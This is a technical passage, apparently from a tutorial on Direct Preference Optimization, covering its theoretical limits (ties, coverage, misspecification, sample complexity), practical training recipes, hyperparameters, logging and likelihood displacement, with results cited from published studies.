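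*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves that IPO's fixed target for the margin can leave a pair in the wrong order even at zero loss, if the reference policy favoured the rejected response strongly enough. With $\beta=0.1$, the IPO target raises the chosen response's log-probability by 5 relative to the rejected one's. If the rejected response's log-probability was 8 higher under the reference policy, it is still 3 higher when the loss reaches zero, so the rejected response is about 20 times as probable as the chosen one.

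#### Ties, and how to check the model

Labellers sometimes have no preference, but the Bradley-Terry model does not allow for ties. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reports that the developers of Llama 3 and Qwen2 trained with DPO only on pairs that had a clear winner. Chen and colleagues tested this practice on several tasks, including translation, where a model wrote 32 translations of each sentence and an automatic metric scored them. The best and worst translations formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a tied pair. Adding the tied pairs to DPO's training data made the translations worse at nearly every distance from the reference policy.

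The tied pairs also kept the policy closer to the reference, since the ideal margin for a tie is zero. Discarding ties therefore improves results but leaves mostly pairs with near-certain preferences, for which the KL penalty is weakest. Chen and colleagues kept the ties without losing quality by replacing the Bradley-Terry model with either of two extensions, from 1967 and 1970, that allow for ties. One, the Rao-Kupper model, sets the probability of a win to $\sigma(m_\theta-\alpha)$, where $\alpha$ reflects how small a difference labellers can detect. With $\alpha=\log 3$, two equally good responses tie half the time.

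Repeated labels for sets of three responses to the same prompt can test the Bradley-Terry assumption. Under this assumption, differences in reward add up, so if 73% of people prefer A to B and 73% prefer B to C, about 88% should prefer A to C. Large departures from such predictions mean that no reward function fits the labels. The repeated labels also show how many pairs have a nearly unanimous preference.

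### The data cover what the policy may come to produce

For each preference pair, the DPO loss depends only on the ratio of the two responses' probabilities. If training halves both probabilities, the loss stays the same. But the probabilities of all responses sum to 1, so the lost probability has to go to other responses. These may not appear in any preference pair, and no term in the loss controls how much they gain.

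In an extreme example from *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024), the reference policy gives two responses a probability of 0.5 each and never produces a third. The data contain one pair, in which the first response is preferred to the second. A policy that gives the three responses probabilities of 0.1, 0 and 0.9 minimises the DPO loss, because the second response has a probability of zero and the first does not. RLHF can't produce this policy, because its optimal policy multiplies each reference probability by a finite factor, which leaves the third response at zero. Xu and colleagues prove that every policy RLHF can reach minimises the DPO loss, but that RLHF can't reach some of the policies that do.

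The example depends on a unanimous preference, which makes the ideal margin infinite. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) show in *The Importance of Online Data* that the problem remains when rewards are finite and DPO has learned them almost perfectly. Starting from the best policy for the same three responses, lowering the implicit reward of the first two by 0.01 each, with $\beta=0.1$, multiplies both probabilities by $e^{-0.1}$, or 0.905. The remaining 9.5% goes to the third response. The margin between the first two hasn't changed, but the KL divergence from the reference policy is infinite. A real language model never gives a response a probability of exactly zero, so the divergence would be finite, though it could still be very large.

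RLHF controls this kind of drift because it computes the KL penalty on responses that the policy has just generated. If the policy starts producing the third response, that response appears in the samples and the penalty rises. DPO is derived from an objective with the same penalty, but its loss uses log-ratios only for responses in the dataset.

Song and colleagues make this precise for pairs sampled from the reference policy. Their global coverage condition requires a constant $C$ such that

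$$\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\le C$$

for every prompt, every response and every policy $\pi$ that the network could represent. DPO has no performance guarantee without this condition. With it, DPO's shortfall from the best policy is at most of order $C\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the average squared error of the implicit reward on the reference policy's own responses.

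RLHF needs the condition only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference. If the reward model's scores all lie between $-R$ and $R$, no policy can raise the average score by more than $2R$. At a KL divergence above $2R/\beta$, the KL penalty would exceed any possible gain in score, so the RLHF policy stays within that limit. The constant for this smaller set of policies is never larger than the global one, though Song and colleagues note that it can still be large.

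Which unseen responses gain probability depends on how the network generalises. Xu and colleagues trained small networks on eight prompts with eight possible responses each, using pairs that covered only some of the responses. DPO raised the probability of one unseen response from 0.11 to 0.23. The explicit reward model also gave some unseen responses high scores, but the KL penalty kept PPO from exploiting those scores.

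Generalising to unseen responses can also help. If both responses in a pair are poor, training should move probability from both to something better. Song and colleagues construct a case in which the best response appears in no pair, but DPO correctly raises its probability because it shares features with responses that do. If the network treated every response separately, DPO could just as easily raise the probability of a bad one.

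IPO doesn't solve the coverage problem. Azar and colleagues show that if the pairs never include one of three responses, infinitely many policies minimise the IPO loss. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) notes that IPO controls the ratio between the probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses, but not how far each probability moves from the reference.

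An easy way to check coverage after training is to sample responses from the trained policy on held-out prompts and average $\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ over them, which estimates the KL divergence from the reference policy. Responses in the preference pairs can't be used for this estimate, because the trained policy may no longer produce them. It also helps to read the samples with the largest log-ratios and check whether the dataset contains anything similar.

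Song and colleagues use the same measurement in a training method, hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO), which adds a KL penalty to the DPO loss and computes it on fresh samples from the policy. The samples need no labels or reward model, but generating them takes time. On summaries of Reddit posts, HyPO reduced the KL divergence of a 2.8-billion-parameter model from 69 to 49 and raised its win rate, as judged by GPT-4, from 44% to 51%. With Llama 3 8B, ordinary DPO lowered the score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it at 8.09.

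### The network can represent the best policy

The derivation treats $\pi^*$ as any distribution over responses. A neural network can represent only some distributions, because every response shares the same parameters. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, show what can go wrong with a prompt that has three possible responses, with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The policy has a single parameter, $t$, and gives the responses probabilities proportional to

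$$e^{t},\qquad e^{-t},\qquad 1$$

The reference policy has $t=0$, so each response has a probability of one third and the average reward is 2. A positive $t$ favours response 1, and a negative $t$ favours response 2, the best response. No value of $t$ makes both responses 1 and 2 more probable relative to response 3.

Suppose almost all the comparisons are between responses 1 and 3. The true reward of response 1 minus that of response 3 is 1, and the same difference in implicit reward is $\beta t$, so DPO sets $\beta t=1$. With $\beta=5$, $t$ is 0.2. This correctly raises response 1 above response 3, but the same parameter also lowers response 2.

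| Policy, with $\beta=5$ | $t$ | Response 1 | Response 2 (best) | Response 3 | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 2.00 |
| DPO, almost all pairs 1 against 3 | 0.2 | 0.402 | 0.269 | 0.329 | 1.94 |
| DPO, equal numbers of all three pairs | −0.085 | 0.305 | 0.362 | 0.333 | 2.03 |
| RLHF with the true reward | −0.11 | 0.297 | 0.371 | 0.332 | 2.04 |
| Best policy without the restriction | none | 0.329 | 0.402 | 0.269 | 2.13 |

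In one example with three kinds of comparison, DPO made the policy worse than the reference policy it started from, even though the labels followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly, the data were unlimited and the reference policy covered every response. DPO improved the policy when the data contained equal numbers of all three comparisons. RLHF with the true reward can't lower the average reward below the reference policy's, because it could always keep the reference policy, which incurs no KL penalty.

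Gopalan and colleagues prove that DPO always finds the implicit reward whose predicted preferences come closest to the true ones, weighting each kind of comparison by how often it appears in the data. If some policy fits every preference exactly, the weights make no difference. Otherwise, the mix of comparisons determines which errors DPO makes. Song and colleagues' guarantee doesn't rule out these errors, because it assumes that the implicit reward is accurate.

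This example has one parameter, whereas language models have billions, and $\beta=5$ is much larger than usual. The analysis is also approximate and holds only near the reference policy. It shows how DPO can fail but not how often real models fail this way.

#### AuxDPO

Gopalan and colleagues' remedy, AuxDPO, gives every response in the training data an extra trainable number, $\delta$, and adds the difference to the margin:

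$$-\log\sigma\big(m_\theta+\delta_w-\delta_l\big)$$

The extra numbers account for the part of the reward that the policy can't express. Left free, they could fit all the preferences by themselves and the policy would learn nothing. AuxDPO therefore adds a penalty on

$$\Big\|\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i}\delta_i\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i\mid x_i)\Big\|^2$$

where the sum runs over all $2n$ responses in the $n$ pairs. Near the reference policy, a change in the rewards affects the RLHF solution only if it changes this kind of average. Keeping the average near zero restricts $\delta$ to changes that leave the RLHF solution where it was.

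In the three-response example, the gradients are 1, −1 and 0, so the penalty is zero when responses 1 and 2 have the same $\delta$. Setting $\delta$ to 1.5 for those two responses and 0 for the third, with $t$ at −0.1, reproduces all three differences in reward exactly. As long as the data contain some of each comparison, the proportions of the comparisons no longer matter, and $t$ is close to the −0.11 that RLHF produces.

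Gopalan and colleagues compared AuxDPO with DPO, IPO and another variant, DPOP, on three models with between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters. They trained the models on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, and tested them on other data. On RewardBench 2, they measured accuracy as how often a model scored the chosen response above the rejected one. DPO raised the accuracy of the 8-billion-parameter Llama model by 14%, and AuxDPO raised it by 32%. For the smallest model, DPO lowered accuracy by 8% and AuxDPO raised it by 18%. When the Llama model generated answers to MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions, its accuracy was 25% before training, 27% after DPO, 32% after IPO and 39% after AuxDPO. AuxDPO scored highest in every comparison except one, in which IPO did.

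AuxDPO's advantage was also large when training updated only the last block of the network or a small set of added weights. This fits the misspecification explanation, because a policy with fewer trainable parameters can represent fewer distributions. But AuxDPO also did better when training updated the whole network, and the experiments didn't measure how badly the policies were misspecified. AuxDPO's extra numbers may also help by absorbing part of each margin, which would regularise training.

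One way to test for this problem is to retrain on a different mix of comparisons with the same number of pairs. If the results change much more than they do between two random samples of the original data, the policy probably can't fit all the preferences at once. Training more of the network's parameters should then reduce the effect.

### When the reward model is the weak part

RLHF also depends on what a network can represent, because it needs a reward model as well as a policy. In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2026) work out which method performs better when the reward model or the policy is misspecified, meaning that no setting of its parameters gives the right answer. They assume unlimited data and perfect optimisation, and judge each policy by its true average reward minus the KL penalty.

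| | The reward model can represent the true reward | The reward model can't |
|---|---|---|
| **The policy can represent the best policy** | Both methods find the best policy | DPO finds the best policy; RLHF may not |
| **The policy can't** | RLHF finds the best available policy; DPO may not | Either method can win |

DPO does better than RLHF when the policy can represent a difference between responses that the reward model can't. In the earlier example of three messages to a manager, A invents a storm, B is factual but too long, and C is exactly right. Suppose the reward model can detect invented facts but can't count sentences. It gives B and C the same score, so RLHF multiplies their probabilities by the same factor, and B stays 1.5 times as probable as C, as it was under the reference policy. The reinforcement learning stage can't recover the difference that the reward model missed.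 DPO trains the policy directly on the preferences, so if the policy can represent the difference between B and C, it learns to make C 1.8 times as probable as B, which is the best ratio for the true rewards.

Shi and colleagues give InstructGPT as an example of such a mismatch, since its reward model was far smaller than its policy. A reward model can also be weak because it had too little training data.

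RLHF does better in the opposite case, where the reward model is accurate but the policy is too limited. It learns the true reward, then searches for the policy with the highest reward among those the network can represent. DPO searches for the policy whose implicit reward best predicts the labels, and this may be a different policy, as in Gopalan and colleagues' example. Online DPO collects new pairs from the current policy during training. Shi and colleagues prove that it can't always match RLHF in this case, even with a sampling method that makes its loss approximate the RLHF objective.

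If neither network is adequate, the outcome depends on what each can represent. When the reward model can represent exactly the same rewards as the policy can implicitly, RLHF and ordinary DPO give equally good policies, and online DPO can beat both. When one can represent more than the other, Shi and colleagues construct examples in which RLHF does better and others in which DPO does, so a more flexible reward model doesn't guarantee an advantage for RLHF. In every case, each method finds the best available policy for the reward it has learned, so their relative performance depends on which learned reward is better.

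#### Why the policy has the harder job

Although DPO wins when the reward model is weak, Shi and colleagues argue that a policy is more likely to be misspecified than a reward model of the same size. A reward model reads a finished response and outputs one number. A policy has to choose each token before the rest of the response exists, so it must learn how good the likely endings are. The best policy chooses the next token $y_t$ with probability

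$$\pi^*(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\,\exp\!\big(q^*(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})/\beta\big)$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens so far. At the last token, $q^*$ is the reward of the whole response. At every earlier token, it is a kind of average of the values at the next step, weighted by how likely the reference policy is to continue in each way:

$$q^*(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})=\beta\log\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x,\,y_{\le t})}\Big[\exp\!\big(q^*(s\mid x,y_{\le t})/\beta\big)\Big]$$

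Suppose a message gets a reward of 0 if it contains a made-up excuse and 1 otherwise. The reference policy makes up an excuse 80% of the time after starting with "Because", but only 10% of the time after starting with "My". With $\beta=1$, $q^*$ is 0.30 for "Because" and 0.93 for "My", so the best policy roughly halves the odds of starting with "Because". The reward model doesn't need to learn anything about the opening word, since the word itself does no harm, but the policy needs to learn how the reference policy tends to continue after each opening. A different reference policy would therefore change the target.

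#### Small experiments with GPT-2

Shi and colleagues tested the four cases on a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, trained to answer questions safely. They treated the scores from an existing harmlessness model as the true reward. For RLHF, they used either this model or a weak reward model in which they trained only the last block and the output layer. To weaken the policy, they froze the first half of its blocks.

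RLHF did better than DPO with the true reward and a weak policy, but worse with a weak reward model and a full policy. It also did worse when both were weak, which Shi and colleagues attribute to the reward model being too weak. When both were strong, RLHF came to outperform DPO as they scaled the rewards from 0.4 to 4, which their theory predicts.

These tests used online DPO, so they don't show directly how DPO performs on a fixed dataset. They were also small, with three runs per condition. Shi and colleagues cite larger studies in support, including the original DPO experiments, in which DPO beat PPO trained with a fairly weak reward model. But in one of those experiments, Rafailov and colleagues also gave PPO the true reward and DPO still won, so a weak reward model can't fully explain DPO's advantage.

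### There are enough pairs

Even if the reward model and the policy can both represent the right answer, they have to learn it from a limited number of comparisons. Shi and colleagues show that DPO can need many more comparisons than RLHF, because what the policy has to learn may be more complicated than the reward.

The proof uses a task in which the model outputs two tokens. Each choice has $d$ features, but the part of the reward that depends on the first token uses only $k$ of them, with $k$ much smaller than $d$. People choosing a phone, for instance, may care about its price and battery and ignore most of its specifications. Training a reward model can include a search for a solution that uses few features, but this doesn't work for the policy, because its value for the first token also includes what the reference policy is likely to do next, which may depend on every feature.

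With $n$ preference pairs, the average squared error in the predicted differences in reward is of order

$$\frac{k\log d}{n}\ \text{ for the reward model,}\qquad\frac{d}{n}\ \text{ for DPO}$$

The number of pairs the reward model needs grows mainly with the number of features that matter, while the number DPO needs grows with the total number of features. If $k = 10$ of $d = 1{,}000$ features matter, $k\log d$ is about 69, so DPO would need roughly 14 times as many pairs for the same error, ignoring constant factors. Another theorem shows that the gap can carry over to the policies the two methods produce.

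The reward model result depends on a method that strictly limits how many features it uses, which is hard to compute when there are many features. A more practical method has a weaker guarantee, with error of order $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$. The proof that DPO's error can't be lower than order $d/n$ applies when $n$ is at least of order $d^2$, and at those sample sizes the practical method's guarantee is no better than DPO's error. So the proof doesn't establish an advantage for reward models trained in the usual way, without searching for sparse solutions.

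Shi and colleagues therefore also compared the two methods under ordinary training. They trained one copy of their GPT-2 model with DPO and another as a reward model, using between 1,000 and 9,000 pairs from a safety dataset. The explicit reward model did better than the DPO model as the number of pairs fell, whether the labels marked the better answer overall or the safer one. This agrees with the theory, although the experiment can't show that sparsity was the reason. Studies of larger models have also measured how accurately implicit and explicit rewards rank new responses.

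One can check whether a dataset is large enough by training on a quarter, a half and all of it, and measuring how often the implicit reward ranks held-out pairs correctly. If the accuracy is still rising at the full size, more pairs should help. Training an explicit reward model on the same subsets, starting from the same SFT model, shows whether it would learn more from the existing pairs than the implicit reward does.

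## Setting up a DPO run and spotting its faults

Training takes less time than the rest of a DPO run. The Allen Institute for AI trained an 8-billion-parameter model with DPO in 10 hours on eight GPUs, according to *Tulu 3* (2024), its report on a family of openly documented models. But a poor choice of pairs or settings can leave a model worse than it started. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model with many combinations of learning rate and $\beta$. The best of the resulting models had an estimated 73% chance of beating the SFT model in a pairwise comparison, while the worst performed below it.

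### The starting model and the prompts

DPO should start from an SFT model that already writes responses roughly like those in the pairs. If no such model exists, Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tune on the chosen responses. Some developers now put DPO later in the sequence. The Swiss models in *Apertus 1.5* (2026) went through reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards before DPO, while Tülu 3 used the opposite order.

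The dataset needs many different prompts. Tülu 3 reports that increasing the number of unique prompts raised scores on several benchmarks. Expanding UltraFeedback from 64,000 pairs to 383,000 by pairing more combinations of responses to the same prompts left the average score about the same. New prompts worked slightly better than prompts already used in SFT, although the best mixture contained both.

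### Where the pairs come from

For each prompt, the Tülu 3 team sampled responses from four models in a varied pool. GPT-4o then rated each response from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and how well it followed instructions. The response with the highest average rating became the chosen response, and a random lower-scoring one became the rejected response.

The team also tested on-policy data, meaning responses from the SFT model they were about to train. Using the same prompts, they compared pairs generated entirely by other models, pairs with one response from the SFT model, and a mixture of both kinds. Including the SFT model's responses raised the average benchmark score. One likely reason is that these pairs contain responses the policy actually produces, so the loss acts directly on its typical outputs. When both responses come from other models, the pair may correct a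 mistake the policy never makes.

Online DPO takes this further by generating new pairs from the current policy for every batch. The Apertus team compared it with ordinary, or offline, DPO on their 8-billion-parameter model, starting both from the same SFT checkpoint. On IFEval, which tests instructions that a program can check, the SFT model scored 80.2. The score was 80.0 after offline DPO and 86.1 after online DPO. On Multi-IF, a version with several turns, the SFT model scored 74.0, rising to 77.2 with offline DPO and 81.4 with online DPO. The offline and online recipes also used different judges, learning rates and forms of the loss, so the source of the responses may not explain the whole difference. Online DPO failed at first on the 70-billion-parameter model, which began to give short, brittle responses. The team fixed this by running offline DPO first.

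Developers can also build a flaw into the rejected response. To teach precise instruction-following, the Tülu 3 team had GPT-4o rewrite a prompt to relax one constraint. A request for a four-line poem might become a request for a poem of any length. The team used the response to the new prompt as the rejected response to the original one. Adding nearly 20,000 such pairs raised the IFEval score considerably, but similar pairs for maths and coding didn't improve those skills.

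### How far apart the two responses should be

The chosen response doesn't have to be better than what the model can already write. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that the difference in quality within a pair can be enough to improve a model, even if both responses are weak.

The first test used a feature that can be counted, the number of bold section headings in an answer. Before training, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model wrote an average of 5.9 headings per answer. SFT on answers with three headings reduced the average to 4.4. DPO on pairs in which the preferred answer had three headings and the rejected answer had two raised it to 81, and the model turned nearly every word into a heading. DPO had almost no effect when both answers in each pair had three headings.

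In a larger test, Geng and colleagues replaced the Tülu 3 preference data with responses from two small models. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote every chosen response and a 1.5-billion-parameter one wrote every rejected response, with no judge. DPO on these pairs raised the Tülu 3 SFT model's average over 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4. The original data, built with much stronger models and GPT-4o as the judge, gave 63.0.

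Geng and colleagues then tried all 21 pairings of seven Qwen models. Results improved as the gap between the chosen and rejected responses grew to about 0.55 points on GPT-4o's five-point scale, then levelled off. Better chosen responses also helped, but they added little once the model writing them was about as capable as the one being trained. The two pairings that made the model worse both used the 72-billion-parameter model to write the chosen responses and one of the next two sizes down to write the rejected ones. Geng and colleagues suspect that the loss was lowering the probability of answers that were better than the model's own.

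Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, reach a different conclusion. In their experiments, better chosen responses consistently helped, even when the gap stayed the same, while changing the quality of the rejected responses made little difference. They also derive the policy that minimises the DPO loss when the chosen and rejected responses for a prompt are independent draws from two distributions, $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$:

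$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Pan and colleagues take this as evidence that the chosen responses matter most. But under the formula, a model can also go beyond them. If a response is 1.5 times as common among the chosen responses as among the rejected ones, then with $\beta=0.1$ its weight grows by a factor of $1.5^{10}$, or about 58. This may be why a preference for three headings over two led to 81 headings. Both sets of experiments support the cautious rule that the chosen responses should be at least about as good as the model's own and clearly better than the rejected ones.

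Using only two models to write the responses carries another risk. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, point out that the two models also differ in habits that have nothing to do with quality. Suppose the larger model uses bold headings in a fraction $p_c$ of its answers and the smaller one in a fraction $p_r$. Someone who looked only for headings could pick out the chosen response with accuracy

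$$\tfrac12+\tfrac12\,|p_c-p_r|$$

With fractions of 90% and 30%, the accuracy is 80%. More data from the same two models would not reduce this accuracy, and DPO can lower its loss by learning the habit.

Curci and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model on its original preference data, which came from many models and a judge, and its average score rose by 4.8 points. When they instead used responses from a single pair of models, the score changed by an average of −0.1 points across several pairs. Responses from nine models, still without a judge, worked better than single pairs for three of the four models they trained, but not as well as the judged data. Geng and colleagues' recipe therefore doesn't work for every model and dataset.

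Less visible habits can also carry over. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that the trained model's rate of sycophancy (agreeing with users to please them) correlated with the ratio between the rates of the two models that generated its training data. Developers should therefore compare the two models on traits they don't want to change before using a fixed pair.

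### Choosing the labeller

Judge models now label most large preference datasets, and the choice among strong judges seems to matter little. The Tülu 3 team had five models label the same 10,000 prompts and trained with DPO on each set of labels. Average scores ranged only from 56.6, with a 70-billion-parameter Llama judge, to 57.3, with GPT-4o. Even the relative size of the models that wrote the responses can serve as a rough label. In Geng and colleagues' best dataset, GPT-4o preferred the larger model's response in 80.5% of pairs.

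If the judge scores in whole numbers, many responses tie. The Apertus team instead took the average of the five possible ratings, weighted by the probability the judge gave to each. A judge that puts 70% on a rating of 4 and 30% on a rating of 5 gives a score of 4.3. For the offline data, the team collected responses from 24 models and paired the highest-scoring response to each prompt with the lowest-scoring one.

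For online DPO, the judge has to keep up with training, so the team switched from a 235-billion-parameter judge to one with 27 billion parameters and scored only helpfulness. The smaller judge did at least as well on outside tests of preference judgement, and scores for the four qualities were highly correlated anyway. Judges do share some biases, such as a taste for long or heavily formatted answers, and people should read a sample of the pairs before training. (Wrong or poisoned labels are a separate problem.)

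### Computing and caching the log-probabilities

The responses in an offline dataset are fixed, so the reference log-probabilities never change. The Tülu 3 team computed them once before training and stored them, which removed the reference policy from GPU memory. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) does the same. The Tülu 3 team also processed the chosen and rejected responses one after the other instead of together, which reduced peak memory further. Neither change had much effect on the training loss. Online DPO generates new responses during training, so the reference policy has to process them then.

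Cached reference log-probabilities are correct only if training uses the same tokeniser, chat template and length limit as the run that computed them. Before the first update, the policy equals the reference policy, so every margin should be zero and the loss should be $\log 2$, or 0.693. A clear departure from these values means that the cached log-probabilities don't match the policy's.

The length limit can also damage the data. If the program cuts the worse response at 2,048 tokens, the mistake that made it worse may be in the missing part. In one of its experiments, *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer* used only pairs in which both sequences fit within the limit.

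The DPO loss counts the tokens in the response but not those in the prompt, and some response tokens can be left out too. Meta left out special formatting tokens, such as the one that marks the end of a response, when it trained Llama 3 (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024). With these tokens in the loss, the model sometimes repeated itself at the end of an answer or stopped abruptly. Meta's explanation is that the tokens appear in both the preferred and the rejected response, so the loss pushes their probability up and down at the same time.

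### Beta, learning rate and number of passes

Each recipe in the table used one pass through its data. Length-normalised DPO divides each response's log-ratio by its number of tokens. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a later family of models from the Allen Institute for AI.

| Recipe | Loss | $\beta$ | Learning rate | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B (2024) | Length-normalised | 5 | $5\times10^{-7}$ | 271,409 |
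| Tülu 3 70B (2024) | Length-normalised | 5 | $2\times10^{-7}$ | 334,302 |
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct (2025) | Length-normalised | 5 | $1\times10^{-6}$ | 260,000 |
| Olmo 3 32B Think (2025) | Length-normalised | 5 | $7\times10^{-8}$ | 200,000 |
| Apertus 1.5 70B, offline stage (2026) | Length-normalised | 25 | $1\times10^{-6}$ | 245,898 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B, online (2026) | Ordinary | 0.1 | $5\times10^{-6}$ | 242,688 |

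The length-normalised and ordinary losses need $\beta$ values on different scales. In the length-normalised loss, a $\beta$ of 5 gives the total log-ratio of a 500-token response a weight of $5/500$, the same as a $\beta$ of 0.01 in the ordinary loss. For a 50-token response, the equivalent is 0.1. A $\beta$ of 5 copied into the ordinary loss would therefore be hundreds of times too large for long responses.

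Learning rates for DPO are usually low. Swamy and colleagues used $3\times10^{-7}$ and found that a low rate gave much better results throughout their experiments. The rates in the table still vary widely. For example, the rate for Olmo 3's reasoning model, "Think", is less than a tenth of that for its Instruct model.

More passes over the data can undo the benefit of the first. In a test on UltraFeedback, the Tülu 3 team started from an SFT model with an average score of 55.7. One pass of length-normalised DPO raised the score to 57.3, but three passes with the same $\beta$ and learning rate lowered it to 53.4. With a fifth of the learning rate, three passes gave 56.1.

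These settings are only starting points. Mahadik and colleagues trained Qwen3 models of five sizes with the same nine combinations of learning rate and $\beta$ on two datasets. For the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models, the best combination on one dataset was the worst on the other. The best setting also depended on the test. Their 4-billion-parameter model did best on chat benchmarks with a learning rate of $4\times10^{-7}$ and best on knowledge and reasoning tests with $2\times10^{-6}$.

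Short runs reduce the compute needed to search for good settings. After about 30% of training, the ranking of the settings correlated with the final ranking at between 0.63 and 0.90, depending on model size. Developers can therefore try several combinations on the model and data they intend to use, drop the weakest at that point and finish the rest. Mahadik and colleagues ran each setting only once, so small differences between settings may be due to chance.

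### What to log

The best figures to plot from the TRL library's logs are the separate implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected responses, because the margin between them does not show which has changed. Dividing an implicit reward by $\beta$ gives the change in the response's log-probability since the start of training.

Loss on held-out pairs is a poor guide to model quality. Mahadik and colleagues scored settings from 0 (the best available) to 1 (the worst). The settings with the lowest held-out loss scored an average of 0.53 across all their benchmarks.

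All these figures come from responses in the dataset, so the log should also include samples from the policy. The policy can answer a fixed set of held-out prompts every few hundred steps. The useful measurements are the average length of the answers, the policy's estimated KL divergence from the reference policy, and the share of answers that a judge prefers to the SFT model's. A person should also read some of the answers.

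### Likelihood displacement

In the earlier example with $\beta=0.1$, the reference policy's log-probabilities were −40 for the chosen response and −38 for the rejected one. The table compares the policy produced by the good updates with another policy that has the same margin.

| | $\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)$ | $\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)$ | Implicit rewards | Margin | Probability of $y_w$ relative to the reference |
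|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen response gains | −38 | −41 | 0.2 and −0.3 | 0.5 | 7.4 times |
| Both responses lose | −42 | −45 | −0.2 and −0.7 | 0.5 | 0.135 times |

Both policies have a loss of 0.474, but under the second the chosen response is only about an eighth as likely as it was before training. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term likelihood displacement for cases where the average log-probability of the chosen responses falls along with the loss. The displacement is harmless if the responses that gain the lost probability are just as good.

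Razin and colleagues found that a fall in the preferred response's probability can be harmful even in a very simple case. They used DPO to train models on one prompt with single-token responses. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten runs. Much of the lost probability went to "Yes".

A toy model shows how this can happen. A language model summarises the text so far in a list of numbers called a hidden embedding, and the score of each possible next token depends on how well that token's list of weights matches the embedding. Suppose the embedding is a single number, $h$, and each token's score is a constant plus $h$ times its weight. The weights are 1 for "Yes", −1 for "No" and −2 for "Never". If training changes only $h$, it must raise $h$ to make "No" more likely relative to "Never", and this also raises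 the score of "Yes".

| Token | Weight | Probability before | Probability after raising $h$ by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 1 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| No (chosen) | −1 | 0.85 | 0.53 |
| Never (rejected) | −2 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

Training made "No" 46 times as likely as "Never", up from 17 times, as the DPO loss is designed to do. But the two words have similar meanings, so the difference between their weight vectors points towards "Yes".

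For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a measure of similarity called the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let $H_w$ and $H_l$ be the sums of the model's hidden embeddings over the tokens of the chosen and rejected responses. The score is

$$\text{CHES}=\langle H_w,H_l\rangle-\lVert H_w\rVert^2$$

where the angle brackets stand for the inner product, which is large when two vectors point the same way. A higher score means that the model represents the two responses more similarly. To test the score, Razin and colleagues trained on sets of 512 UltraFeedback pairs from five points in its range. The chosen responses lost more probability as the score rose, and in the sets with the lowest scores they gained probability. Counting how many edits turn one response into the other did not predict displacement.

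#### The effect on refusals

Displacement made two chat models less safe when Razin and colleagues used DPO to train them to refuse unsafe prompts. They had each model generate two responses to every prompt and labelled refusals as preferred over compliance. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, and a reward model ranked them. After training, the refusal rate on the training prompts had fallen from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT.

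The responses in these pairs were on-policy, so on-policy data does not prevent displacement. It may make displacement more likely, because two samples from the same model are often similar. When Razin and colleagues used responses from a varied set of models, with human labels, refusals didn't decline.

Both of these models date from 2024, but researchers have kept seeing displacement since then. In 2025, Geng and colleagues observed it in the two pairings that made their model worse. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites 11 papers that describe it, and *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) calls it a critical issue. Displacement doesn't always make a model worse, since many models have improved on general benchmarks after DPO. Razin and colleagues think it is often harmless in that setting.

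#### The sign and the remedies

Displacement appears in the logs as a chosen reward that falls below zero while the margin grows. A small fall is not necessarily a fault, since it can happen even under the best policy. A large fall is a reason to read samples from the policy and find out which responses have become more likely, especially on prompts where the wrong answer would be dangerous.

One remedy is to remove pairs whose responses are too similar. Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of their pairs with the lowest CHES scores, and DPO then raised refusal rates. Keeping up to 15% also worked, but refusal rates fell again when they kept more. They divided the embedding sums by the length of each response, because the score without this division tends to be low when the chosen response is longer. Filtering on that score could teach the model to write longer answers.

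Another is to change the loss. Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues proposed DPO-Positive in *Smaug* (2024). It subtracts a penalty from the margin whenever the chosen response is less likely than it was under the reference policy:

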